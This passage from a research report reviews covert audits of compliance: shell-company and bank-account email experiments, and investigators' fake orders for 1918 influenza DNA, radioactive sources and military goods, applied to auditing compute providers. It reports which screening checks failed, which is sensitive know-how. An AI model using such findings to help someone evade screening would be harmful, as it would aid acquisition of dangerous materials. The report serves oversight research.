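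American firms did not answer 2,336 of the 2,996 approaches. Of the 660 replies, 324 were refusals, 274 (42 percent) offered a company without identification, and only ten asked for a certified document. American law firms answered about 17 percent of the emails, while specialist company-formation firms answered about 56 percent. Among countries that received at least 25 approaches, only Kenya had a worse record than the American formation firms.

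The most likely explanation for the tax havens' good record is international pressure. The FATF published its first blacklist in 2000, and most of the places on it were tax havens, whose economies depend on this business. Many of them later licensed the firms that form companies. The experiment cannot prove that pressure was the cause, because the researchers could randomise which emails they sent but not which countries came under pressure. It does show that small or poor jurisdictions can manage the checks.

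Whether firms in developing countries did better than firms in OECD countries depends on the measure. In the data that Allred and colleagues analyse, firms in developing countries were less likely to sell a company without requiring identification (7.9 percent of approaches, against 13.1 percent in OECD countries), but they were also less likely to ask for certified documents (9.6 percent against 13.3 percent). Firms in tax havens did best on both measures, selling without identification in 4.8 percent of approaches and asking for certified documents in 36.5 percent.

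### What happened when the email changed

The randomised emails tested whether firms respond to risk and to reminders of the rules. The table gives the 2012 report's main results for the international sample, which includes 63 American firms.

| Email | Approaches | No ID required | Uncertified ID | Certified ID | Refusal | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
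| Cites the FATF rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Cites the rule and penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Offers a premium | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

The corruption profile is the most direct test of the risk-based approach, and firms largely failed it. A procurement consultant from Uzbekistan who wanted secrecy was offered a company without having to show identification as often as a Norwegian was, though he received fewer replies and fewer requests for certified documents. In their book, Findley and colleagues suspect that the firms inclined to follow the rules dropped out when the risk rose, while the others carried on. Consistent with this, the share of replying firms that asked for certified documents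 was almost the same for both profiles, at 33 and 34 percent. The 2012 report's statement that the corruption risk "reduced compliance" is therefore a little misleading, because some of the firms that would have asked for documents seem to have avoided the customer altogether, which also denied him a company.

Firms were warier of the terrorism profile, so they could evidently notice risk in an email when it was blatant enough. Offers without identification fell from 8.7 to 5.4 percent, which raised the Dodgy Shopping Count from 11.5 to 18.5. In the American sample, the count rose from 9 to 17.4. Again, the firms mostly reacted by not replying, and requests for identification of either kind also became less common.

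*Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013) found that simply citing the law had no significant effect, and the 2017 paper found the same with a larger sample of 1,639 firms. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman's summary of their 2015 paper, reports the same result for the risk and enforcement experiments.

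Mentioning penalties did not help much either. In the 2013 paper, firms that read about possible penalties were less likely to reply and less likely to comply with the FATF standard. In the larger 2017 sample, the only significant overall change was a drop in refusals. The response was stronger in tax havens, where requests for certified documents fell from 39.8 to 23.6 percent and the share of firms that did not reply rose by about ten points. There was some evidence in 2013 that an appeal to norms, in which the consultant wrote that "reputable businessmen" want to do the right thing, increased non-compliance. The appeal had no clear overall effect in 2017, but in tax havens it raised outright refusals from 5.7 to 14.5 percent.

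The results are hard to interpret because the emails that cited the rule, with or without penalties or norms, also said the consultant would rather not give detailed personal information. The placebo email only asked for as much confidentiality as possible. A firm that did not reply to an email citing the rule may have been put off by a customer who knew the rule and hoped to avoid it, and the reminder itself may have had no effect. Separating the two explanations would have required another group of emails that expressed the same reluctance without mentioning any rule.

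One threat did work in the United States. Offers without identification fell from 11.1 to 7.6 percent when the consultant wrote that the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, enforced the disclosure rules. Sharman makes clear in *Global Shell Games*, a blog post about the study, that this claim was false. American firms seem to have cared more about a domestic agency with a reputation for enforcement than firms elsewhere cared about an international body that few of them dealt with. This suggests that, in an audit of compute providers, emails that quote a regulation are unlikely to have much effect unless the provider believes that somebody enforces it.

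The evidence for bribery is weaker than the 2012 paper suggests. The paper states that "a significant proportion can be bribed" to break the rules, because requests for certified documents fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent when the consultant offered extra money for confidentiality. But offers of a company without identification also fell, from 8.7 to 6.0 percent. If anything, offering a bribe made an untraceable company harder to get, although that change was not statistically significant.

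With this many emails, outcomes and types of country, a few differences will look significant by chance. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, including the split by type of country, which limits their ability to pick out convenient results. Allred and colleagues also corrected statistically for the number of comparisons. Many of their results were no longer significant after the corrections, but the effects of penalties and norms in tax havens still were.

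### Official grades and firms' behaviour

FATF assessors visit each country, read its laws and grade how well it follows each FATF recommendation, from non-compliant to compliant. Allred and colleagues compared these grades with the share of firms in each country that met the standard in their experiment. The grade on company ownership explained just under 4 percent of the variation in compliance rates across 104 countries. A country one grade higher had a compliance rate about six percentage points higher on average. The grades on two other relevant recommendations, covering checks by banks and by company sellers, explained 1 percent or less.

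Some of this failure comes from measurement problems. On the recommendation that covers company sellers, 70 percent of countries had the lowest grade and none had the highest, so the grades varied too little to explain much. The rates for firms were also rough, because the researchers wrote to about nine firms per country on average and nearly half of the emails went unanswered. Even perfect grades would have matched these rates only loosely.

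The 2022 paper used a different measure of the law, an index of financial-secrecy rules compiled from legal texts and other sources. The index explained 17 percent of the variation in compliance with the FATF standard among roughly 20 jurisdictions with at least ten replies each. With so few jurisdictions, chance could account for a link of that strength. The United States was the main outlier, with rules much better than its firms' practices. Together, the two comparisons suggest that laws are somewhat related to what firms do, but that a government could not rely on its own rules, or an official grade for them, instead of testing the firms.

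### Asking the same firms openly

The researchers later sent the same firms an open survey, which gave different results from the covert emails. Findley and colleagues took this as a warning for the many political scientists who now rely on survey experiments. But the survey was still useful for finding out whether the firms knew the rules, which the covert emails could not show. Allred and colleagues report that roughly 70 percent were unaware of the international standards, with more awareness in tax havens than elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the book's claim that firms flout the standards "even while fully aware" of them. The 70 percent figure may be too high, since a firm that breaks a rule has a motive to say it never heard of it. But if ignorance was common, it does not seem to have been the main obstacle to compliance, since firms that learned of the rule from the email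 behaved much as before.

### The repeat in 2020–21

A decade later, the team repeated the experiment with a wider search for firms. They found over 6,000 and set many aside for a parallel study of bank accounts. They made about 5,400 approaches, with at least three per firm instead of two.

For the World Bank report *Signatures for Sale*, Nielson and Sharman (2022) searched the replies from both studies for offers of nominees, people who sign as a company's director or shareholder on behalf of someone else. Although nobody had asked for a nominee in the emails, about 12 percent of the replies that offered to do business mentioned the service. (The report gives 14 percent, but its numerator includes 75 refusals.) Most of these offers came from firms that asked for the owner's photo ID. These firms know who their customers are, and police can in principle get the names from them, but the firms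 also help keep those names off the public record.

The headline rates changed only a little between rounds. Non-compliance with the FATF standard rose from a published 8.7 percent in the first round to 10 percent in the second, and the Dodgy Shopping Count fell from 11 to 10. The larger changes were in requests for certified documents, which fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent of approaches, and refusals, which rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. Requests for uncertified documents fell from 10.2 to 9.1 percent. Findley and colleagues took these results as a sign that things were, if anything, getting worse. But the rise in refusals matched most of the fall in requests for identification, and a refusal also prevents the buyer from getting an untraceable company.

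The researchers call their conclusions tentative. Neither list of firms was a random sample of the industry, and the wider second search may have added more firms that deal only with domestic customers and never answer foreigners. Between the rounds, some firms had also closed, including Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak, and others had opened. Nobody can tell how much of the difference between the rounds comes from firms changing their behaviour and how much from the researchers writing to different firms.

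Britain and the European Union had also spent the decade building public registers of beneficial owners, which complicates the findings. Owners must declare themselves, but the registers do not verify the entries, and the British one has listed a Mr Jesus Christ resident in "Heaven". A firm that left identification to the register would count as non-compliant in the experiment. Findley and colleagues leave open whether that is a fault in their design or in the registers. They think the rise from 8.7 to 10 percent may be too small to support a strong conclusion, and claim only that it is hard to argue that the rules had become more effective.

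## What happened when the same test was put to banks?

Corporate service providers are often small, and some countries don't regulate them. A large compute provider is more like a bank, with written procedures, a legal department and a constant stream of new customers. After the shell-company experiments, the same team asked about 5,000 banks to open an account for an unknown foreign company. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, published online in the American Journal of Political Science in 2024) reports that banks "only marginally differentiated—if they differentiated at all" between risky and safe companies.

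### Twelve real companies

Lying to a bank in writing can be fraud, so the researchers formed a dozen real companies instead of inventing consultants as they had before. According to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, an article by ICIJ, the journalists' network behind the Panama Papers, the companies from Australia and New Zealand served as the placebo. Others came from Britain, Delaware and California. The British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles represented tax havens, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented corruption, and Pakistan represented terrorist financing.

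*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an early draft of the paper, describes how a research assistant emailed each bank under their own name on behalf of one of the companies. The assistant described the company as a consultancy in two fields where one of the researchers had worked, and asked what an account would cost, how long it would take and which documents the bank would need. Everything in the email was true, though it did not mention the study. The researchers varied the company's turnover at random between $500,000, $3 million and $30 million, and all three figures described real projects. The largest was the same researcher's total income from grants.

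The researchers had a proper list of banks, which they had lacked for company sellers. SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, lists about 34,000 banks, including subsidiaries. The researchers took every head office and a random sample of branches in each country, and found email addresses for about 5,000. They wrote to each three times, at least three months apart. They also asked a separate pool of about 7,000 corporate service providers, intermediaries that often also help customers open bank accounts.

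Half of the emails contained only the basic request. The rest added one or more of five sentences, which

- cited the international standard that banks must identify a company's owner,
- mentioned penalties for breaking the rules,
- said that the company wanted to follow global standards to protect its reputation,
- said that the country's central bank required disclosure, or
- said that the owner valued secrecy and would not reveal his identity.

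Each of the five sentences could be present or absent, so there were 2⁵ = 32 versions of the email. Because secrecy had its own sentence, the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of citing the rule, which was not possible in the shell-company study. The drawback was that some combinations were odd. A few banks must have heard from a company that was keen to follow global standards but refused to name its owner.

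Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a plan to compare each group with the placebo. They calculated that the sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, or about two percentage points in the reply rate. Comparisons involving only some of the companies, such as the Pakistani ones, would be less precise, but a study of this size would still be unlikely to miss a large effect.

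### What the banks answered

In the 2021 draft, banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7 percent. An earlier paper, *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020), breaks down the first round of about 1,000 replies. In that round, 173 banks asked for the beneficial owner's photo ID, 328 offered an account without asking for it, and the remaining half or so refused. These preliminary figures suggest that most banks willing to open an account did not ask for the most important document, the owner's photo ID.

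The researchers counted a bank as compliant if it asked for the owner's photo ID, even an uncertified scan, or a meeting with the owner. A bank that asked only for the passport of the director or of the person writing the email was non-compliant, so the 328 non-compliant banks did not necessarily offer anonymous accounts. ICIJ reports that about a third of the replies asking for identification did not specify that it had to be the owner's. Many banks' checks could therefore have identified the wrong person. On a stricter reading of the FATF standard, requiring certified copies and proof that the company existed, Findley and colleagues estimated that perhaps one bank in a thousand complied.

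The 2020 paper also set out what the researchers expected each change in the email to do. The table compares those expectations with the results in the 2021 draft.

| What the email conveyed | Expected effect on banks | Effect in the 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Owner will not give his identity | More silence and refusals, fewer offers with or without owner ID | As expected, though the rise in silence was only marginally significant |
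| Standard, penalties, reputation or central bank | Little or none | None significant |
| Company from Pakistan | More silence and refusals, fewer offers with or without owner ID | As expected |
| Company from Papua New Guinea or Bangladesh | More silence and refusals, fewer requests for owner ID | More silence only |
| Company from a tax haven | More silence, refusals and requests for owner ID | More silence, but fewer requests for owner ID |
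| Company from the United States | More silence, refusals and requests for owner ID | More silence only |
| Company from Britain | None | More silence |

Banks therefore reacted to the two most alarming emails by turning the customer away. The risk-based approach allows that, but it also requires closer checks on the risky customers a bank does consider, and there was little sign of those. The tax-haven result is the opposite of what the approach calls for. Findley and colleagues considered whether banks were relying on the checks that tax havens make when a company is formed, or were deliberately helping secretive customers, and found neither explanation convincing.

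The risk of crime cannot fully explain why banks replied less often to some companies, since British and American companies also got fewer replies than those from Australia and New Zealand. Foreign banks have a separate reason to avoid Americans, whose accounts they must report to the US tax authority, but they have no equally obvious reason to avoid the British.

Whether a company had a turnover of $500,000 or $30 million made no significant difference to how likely banks were to reply, give it an account or ask who owned it.

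The published paper makes a more cautious claim about risk than the drafts did. In 2021 the researchers wrote that risk made "almost no difference" to banks' willingness to open an account, a phrase that ICIJ repeated. The abstract in *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk – though not reward" and the effects as small. The later wording fits the table better, because banks did respond to some risks.

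The result also surprised other scholars. Before the results came in, the team described the experiment to 116 specialists in international political economy and asked them to predict how banks would respond to each email. According to the 2021 draft, the specialists expected many more and much larger effects than the experiment found. This suggests that the result wasn't obvious in advance, although the specialists were academics who study the rules rather than bank staff who apply them. Some bankers had warned the team that nobody would answer a cold email from a stranger, and more than three-quarters of the emails did go unanswered.

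### Soft screeners and never-responders

A bank that does not reply may be a soft screener, which ignores this customer on purpose, or a never-responder, which does not answer any enquiry from abroad. Soft screeners matter much more for the study because they might have answered a different email, while a criminal could not get an account from a never-responder by email.

To estimate how many banks ignored the real requests because of their content, the researchers sent every bank a harmless enquiry before the experiment began. They asked whether the bank served international customers and whether it could later upgrade a business account to process card payments. About 75 percent of banks did not reply, compared with 77 percent for the real requests. If the harmless enquiry is a fair baseline, only two or three banks in a hundred did not reply because of the real request's content.

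The harmless enquiry is an imperfect baseline because it also came from an unknown foreigner, and a bank that wants no foreign customers might have ignored it for that reason. This would also be a kind of soft screening, but based on a general policy rather than on anything about the company.

The researchers also telephoned 95 randomly chosen silent banks during local office hours, but failed to get through to more than three-quarters of them. Among the banks they reached, some had wrong email addresses, some had staff who spoke no English, and one had fired the employee who received the emails. A few said they could not open accounts from abroad or had to see the customer in person. So few conversations are weak evidence, but most of what the researchers heard suggests that the silent banks were never-responders, meaning they would not have answered any of the emails.

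Random assignment allows a better measure of soft screening. Banks that never respond are, on average, equally common among those emailed by a Pakistani company and those emailed by a New Zealand one, so any extra silence towards the Pakistani company must be a reaction to the email. The comparison shows how many more banks ignored the riskier customer, but not which ones.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022), in *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, made this comparison in a related experiment on intermediaries. They left banks out because approaching one deceptively would have been a crime. Some of their emails came from supposed customers whose names nearly matched those of sanctioned Russian officials. When these customers asked for a shell company, about 6 percent of firms seem to have switched from requesting identification to not replying. The firms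 that stopped replying were thus the more careful ones, as the researchers had suspected in the first shell-company round. When these customers asked for a bank account, there was no significant change.

Findley and colleagues conclude in their draft that most of the silent banks were never-responders, which would not have replied no matter who wrote to them. That seems right, so careful screening probably explains little of the silence. It also means that the results describe the minority of banks that answer strangers from abroad, and these may be more relaxed about risk than the rest.

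### Do staff follow a script?

The researchers' explanation is that banks rely on organisational scripts, routines in which staff sort a request into a familiar type and give the standard answer for that type. Large firms need these routines because thousands of employees have to treat customers consistently, and banks write manuals and checklists to take discretion away from individuals. Many of the replies in the experiment read like templates. A risk-based approach instead requires fairly junior employees to judge unusual customers for themselves.

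In a 2021 speech that Findley and colleagues cite, the president of the FATF described the same problem, saying that most banks and supervisors "take a basic tick-box approach". Sharman told The Economist that banks could not make fine distinctions about risk because they used "standardised, generic procedures" (*A new study finds that dirty money remains easy to hide*, 2021).

It is hard to say what scripts predict. In the 2020 paper, they predicted that banks would pay attention to a company's home country, which fits easily on a form, and ignore the wording of the email unless the owner refused to be identified. In the 2021 draft, they predicted that banks would respond very little to either. An explanation that covers both a reaction and the lack of one is hard to refute. The 2020 version was easier to refute, and it did reasonably well. It was right about the wording and about Pakistan,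 partly right about corruption, and wrong about requests for identification from tax-haven companies.

Intermediaries should provide another test of the idea that organisational routines explain the result. They are much smaller than banks, sometimes a single person, so they have less need for scripts and should react faster to an alarming customer. The January 2021 draft found that they were even less sensitive to risk than banks, which counts against the theory. Yet the abstract of a talk two months later, *Banking Bad* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), describes intermediaries as "more sensitive to varying customer risk". The published abstract is about banks alone and claims only "suggestive support" for the theory, and it would be hard to claim more until the evidence on intermediaries is clearer.

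### Other ways to explain the result

If banks were weighing risks against profits, they should have responded to turnover as well, and they did not. This also counts against the more cynical theory that banks knowingly risk taking on criminals for the money, since such a bank would prefer the richer customer. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone can write "$30 million" in an email, and a sensible bank might ignore the figure until it had seen some accounts. Findley and colleagues also considered behavioural economics, which studies how people depart from strict calculation. It fits some of the results but in some cases predicts larger effects than they found.

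Email may also be the wrong way to open a bank account. The researchers respond that it is a standard channel for all but the richest customers, and cite a US Senate investigation that found more than 20,000 accounts at one bank came from email approaches. The 3,532 replies also show that many banks will discuss an account by email. But banks may reserve serious attention for customers who come with an introduction, and this experiment could not test how banks treat them.

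The corruption emails may also have been less alarming than the researchers intended. Sharman told The Economist that some of the emails were "ridiculously dodgy", which is a fair description of those that refused to name the owner. The corruption emails were much milder. They described a consultancy in Papua New Guinea that works on development assistance, which sounds like an ordinary business, and its location was the only warning sign. It is not surprising that banks reacted more to the secretive owner.

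The sanctions experiment used a far stronger signal, since the first page of Google results for each name was entirely about the sanctions or the case that led to them. In countries with the relevant sanctions laws, intermediaries still made a non-compliant offer in 10 of 236 approaches from sanctioned names, or 4.2 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for ordinary customers. This suggests that a stronger signal is not enough if nobody looks the customer up, although ten offers is a small number and the firms were not banks.

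The hardest explanation to dismiss is that banks do their real checks later. A bank loses nothing by sending every enquirer the same list of documents. Its compliance department can then look closely at the few who return the forms, and may ask the Bangladeshi company many questions that it never asks the New Zealand one. An experiment that stops at the first exchange of emails would not detect this difference. The researchers planned to open some accounts, which would have tested this explanation directly, but the published results cover only the offers and the document requests.

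Some evidence about the later checks comes from inside banks. Findley and colleagues cite a 2011 review by the Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, which found that more than half of the banks it examined did not carry out the required extra checks on high-risk customers. A third did not establish who really owned a corporate account even when the risk of money laundering was very high. Later checks were far from reliable in Britain at the time, but the review is now fifteen years old and covers only one country.

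### From banks to compute providers

Nobody has run this experiment on compute providers, so we can only reason about which findings carry over from banks. The scripts explanation probably applies best to small orders, because a sign-up page follows a fixed script. A researcher should expect the page to treat risky and safe buyers almost the same, except where it asks for something the provider's software is programmed to act on, such as the buyer's country. A sales team handling an order for several hundred chips has fewer customers and more time for each, so it might do better than a bank's enquiries desk.

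Following a script is also less of a problem under the remote-access rule than under anti-money-laundering law. Banks have to judge how risky a customer is, which is hard to do with a form. The remote-access rule depends largely on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and a provider could ask every large customer that. Checking the answers would take more work, but a provider that always asked would be doing much of what the rule requires, even if it treated all its customers alike.

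The confusion over whose passport to request would matter as much for renting out chips as for opening bank accounts, so a study of cloud providers would have to record whom the provider wanted to identify as well as whether it asked for identification.

Unanswered enquiries would probably be less of a problem with compute providers than with banks, because providers routinely sell across borders, while most banks serve their own country and have little interest in unknown foreign customers. The harmless enquiry is still worth copying, because it takes little effort and a small provider with no spare chips may ignore everyone.

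The turnover result is less likely to apply to cloud providers. A bank earns little from a new account whatever the customer claims to be worth, but a provider immediately earns more from a bigger order. The size of the order also affects which rules apply, so a provider that asked more questions about 800 chips than about eight might be responding to the law, the money or both.

The timing of a study could also affect its results. Russia invaded Ukraine between the first round of the sanctions experiment, in 2019 and 2020, and the second, in May 2022. The relevant sanctions law had not changed, but intermediaries became far less likely to answer the sanctioned names, especially in countries that had the law. Firms that had ignored the rule for years began to take it seriously once Russia was widely discussed. Compute providers may likewise be unusually careful in the months after November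 2026, so a study done then could find more screening than one done two years later.

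## What have covert tests of other sensitive sales found?

The bank experiment ended at the first exchange of emails, so it could not show whether a compliance department would have stopped a suspicious company later. In a few other industries, investigators have placed real orders under false names. They tested far fewer sellers than the email studies did, but many of the orders arrived.

### Ordering the DNA of a dangerous virus

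Laboratories buy DNA online from companies that make it to the sequence a customer submits. Some sequences come from dangerous viruses, so a careful company checks both the order and the customer. In 2006 a reporter from The Guardian ordered a segment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London flat, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). The order drew a lot of attention, though one order from one company is weak evidence about the whole industry. In 2009 five large producers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common way to screen orders, and the US government issued voluntary guidance a year later. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* says only that the incident "may have contributed" to these steps, since biologists were already discussing the problem.

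Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, ran a much wider test in 2023 with the FBI's approval. His team ordered fragments of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Esvelt testified to a Senate committee that the buyer gave a false name, had no connection with influenza research and pretended to work for an organisation that does no laboratory work (*Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, 2024). The sample is small, but if the companies were drawn at random from a large industry, the share that would ship to this buyer would lie between 82 and 99 percent.

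It is less clear which check failed. A company that shipped may have looked into the buyer and been satisfied, or it may have seen nothing unusual in the order and not looked. To tell which happened, the team would have needed a comparison, such as an established influenza laboratory placing the same order.

Esvelt adds in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that the DNA was easy to get even from companies that check orders for hazardous sequences. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimates that only about 20 percent of orders go unscreened, yet nearly every company in the test shipped the DNA. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because the estimate counts orders and the test counted companies. But a government that only counted the companies with a screening program would think screening works much better than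 the test suggests.

The companies broke no law, because no law regulated the sale. Their trade group has responded to the wider problem by asking Congress for regulation. In Esvelt's account, the companies do not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people, but nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. That complaint is fair for hard cases but less convincing for this buyer, since a company could probably have discovered for itself that the organisation had no laboratory. Compute providers could make a similar complaint about misuse in general, but less easily about the remote-access rule, which identifies the covered customers mainly by where their parent company has its headquarters.

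The dates don't support crediting the test with the federal rules on buying synthetic DNA. In April 2024, carrying out an executive order from October 2023, the White House published a framework that required anyone spending federal research money to buy DNA from companies that declared they screened orders. Esvelt's team dated its write-up May 2024. The Trump administration ordered a revision in May 2025, and the result appeared on 5 November 2026. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in Science, federally funded researchers must now buy from officially approved suppliers, which have to verify their customers' identities and screen their orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether the agency in charge would get the money to do the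 work.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum to biosecurity incidents, security concerns in both parties and the industry's own support for binding rules. A test could have added to that momentum without causing it. The new policy also leaves out privately funded buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, asks Congress to cover them too in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers, security experts and former White House officials made the same request in an open letter in June 2026, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

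### A stress test planned with the companies

Esvelt's team used one buyer and told none of the companies in advance. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium planned a more elaborate test for 2024 and 2025. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a team of biologists submitting orders through each company's ordinary ordering system, from customers "with different attributes" and for sequences with different levels of risk. The test would follow each order from start to finish, including any questions the company asked before deciding whether to ship.

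Unlike the MIT test, the consortium's test could show whether a company was reacting to the customer or to the sequence, by varying the two separately. This would work best if the consortium assigned customers to companies at random, but its published plan does not mention doing so.

The consortium also wanted DNA companies, law enforcement and national security agencies to help design the test. Companies know which results would help them fix their screening, and the police are less likely to mistake a test for a crime if they helped plan it. But a company that helps design a test knows one is coming. It may be more careful for a few months, which would make its screening look better than it normally is. A researcher could reduce this problem by consulting trade groups rather than sales teams, and by not telling them the dates or who the buyers will be.

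No results appear to be public. The project's page still described the test as a plan in August 2026, and EBRC (2025) asked the government to help trusted third parties develop and pilot such tests. The consortium always planned to give the companies and agencies an anonymised report, so it may have results it chose not to publish.

One argument for that kind of discretion is that a published list of the companies that failed would show outsiders which ones don't screen. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80 percent of companies must screen before the risk falls meaningfully, provided outsiders can't tell which companies don't. Sentinel Bio, which funds the consortium, has set a goal that 90 percent of companies will spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). Checking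 whether the industry has reached that goal requires overall rates from repeated tests, but those can be reported without naming any company.

### Radioactive material for companies that did not exist

Hospitals and builders use small radioactive sources, and a terrorist could use one in a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. To buy one in the United States, a company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over licensing from the NRC. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, published tests of this system in 2007, 2016 and 2022. All three involved category 3 sources, the middle of five danger levels. Such a source can permanently injure someone who handles it for several hours.

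In the earliest of these tests, GAO registered two companies that existed only on paper. According to *Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007), the NRC sent one of them a genuine license after about four weeks without visiting it. The other company applied to a state, but the investigators withdrew when the examiner said she would visit the premises, because there were none. They then sent an altered copy of the genuine license to two suppliers. Both quoted a price and agreed to ship, and one offered twice as many machines as requested, at a volume discount.

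GAO did not buy the machines, because its main purpose was to test the licensing, it thought a purchase would cost public money without proving anything more, and it had nowhere safe to store the material. The NRC suspended the licensing program soon after GAO briefed it on 1 June 2007, and issued new guidance on 12 June. It also stopped presuming that applicants were acting in good faith, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

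Site visits had become standard by the time of the next test, so GAO rented premises for three invented companies but left them unfurnished. Officials visited all three and refused two of the licenses, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016). An official handed the third company its license at the end of the visit. The state that issued it later found that its reviewer had not followed all of its procedures, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, although all three regulators had worked from essentially the same guidance. Two suppliers again agreed to deliver, and their orders together came to a category 2 quantity, which is more dangerous and subject to stricter rules. The state revoked the license. The NRC ran extra training and, repeating the lesson of 2007, reminded the states not to presume good faith.

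GAO concluded that the controls were "effective in two out of our three cases", which may be generous. According to the NRC, the officials who refused had found inadequate safety facilities and incomplete applications. A genuine but disorganised new company could have failed for the same reasons, so the refusals don't show that anyone suspected a fake. GAO could have tested this by having a real start-up with equally bare premises apply.

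The NRC also stressed that GAO "never actually obtained radioactive material". GAO came very close in its next test, described in *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). Two American sellers accepted forged licenses, took payment and shipped the material. Investigators checked each package on arrival and refused to accept it, so the material never left the control of the shipper or the seller. One attempt to buy from abroad failed because the seller contacted the state named on the license, which recognised the forgery and called the FBI. No American regulation required the seller to make that check, and making it lost the seller a sale. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* also mentions an order that failed because of a fraudulent license, probably the same order.

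GAO also planned to test customs inspections but gave up. Some foreign sellers referred it to their American subsidiaries, whose goods would not cross the border, and others would not use the only shipper GAO trusted to bring the material back. Investigators who insist on delivery can test only sellers whose goods they can handle safely.

The NRC reacted more slowly than in 2007, even though the evidence was stronger. It sent sellers a reminder of the existing rules. GAO had recommended that it immediately require sellers to verify category 3 licenses with the regulator, but in March 2024 the commissioners tied 2–2 on a draft rule, according to GAO's follow-up to the 2016 test. GAO still listed both of its 2022 recommendations as open in March 2026. NRC officials did not dispute what had happened, but argued that a category 3 source would do too little harm to justify an emergency order.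 Further tests of the sellers would not have resolved this disagreement, because the officials considered only deaths and immediate health effects, whereas GAO also counted deaths from evacuation and billions of dollars in economic damage.

### Military goods and a missing duty to check

In 2008 and 2009 GAO tried to buy military items and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009) reports twelve cases. Investigators used an invented company and false names to buy ten kinds of item, including a night-vision device and a chip that can help steer a missile. A distributor lent an investigator two encrypted radios after seeing a driver's license, and offered the investigator a job selling them. The remaining item cost over $7,500, so GAO only got a quote and the seller's confirmation that it would have sold the item without any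 verification.

The sellers had no legal duty to investigate the buyer. American law controlled the export of these goods but not their sale within the country, unless the seller had reason to know that the buyer meant to export them or represented a foreign government. Similarly, before November 2026 the law controlled the export of chips but mostly not their rental. In both cases, a test in which a stranger got something sensitive would not necessarily show that the seller had done wrong.

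GAO then told the sellers about the test and interviewed them. One distributor said that it always asked for military identification, but it had not asked the investigator, and the manufacturer ended the distributor's right to sell the product. Another seller had looked up the buyer, whose identity was fictitious, in public records and found nothing suspicious. An email study that recorded whether firms made checks would have rated that seller well. A manufacturer pointed out that the sale had shown none of the Commerce Department's published warning signs, and Kutz agreed.

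GAO also posted dummy versions of some items abroad, with the help of the manufacturers and a foreign police force, and nobody opened the parcels. Officials told GAO they could not search everything leaving the country. Kutz concluded that the goods had to be stopped at the point of sale, which would have required a change in the law. But *Military and Dual-Use Technology* (2009), GAO's official summary, lists no recommendations.

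In a later test, GAO posed as a fictitious police agency and obtained about 100 items of controlled military surplus, worth $1.2 million, from the Pentagon's logistics agency, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Logistics Agency Transferred Sensitive Military Surplus to GAO Sleeper Purchasers* (2017).

### What an offer proves and what a delivery proves

The table sets the main tests beside the first round of the shell-company experiment.

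| Test | Number tried | Where it ended | Result | Placebo profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus DNA, 2023 | 38 companies | Delivery | 36 shipped | No |
| Radioactive sources, 2007 | 2 regulators, 2 sellers | Agreement to ship | 1 license, both sellers agreed | No |
| Radioactive sources, 2016 | 3 regulators, 2 sellers | Agreement to ship | 1 license, both sellers agreed | No |
| Radioactive sources, 2022 | At least 3 sellers | Delivery, refused at the door | 2 delivered, 1 caught the forgery | No |
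| Military and dual-use goods, 2009 | 12 cases | Mostly delivery | 10 bought, 1 lent, 1 quoted | No |
| Shell companies, 2011–12 | 3,773 firms | Offer | 616 offers without identification in 7,146 approaches | Yes |

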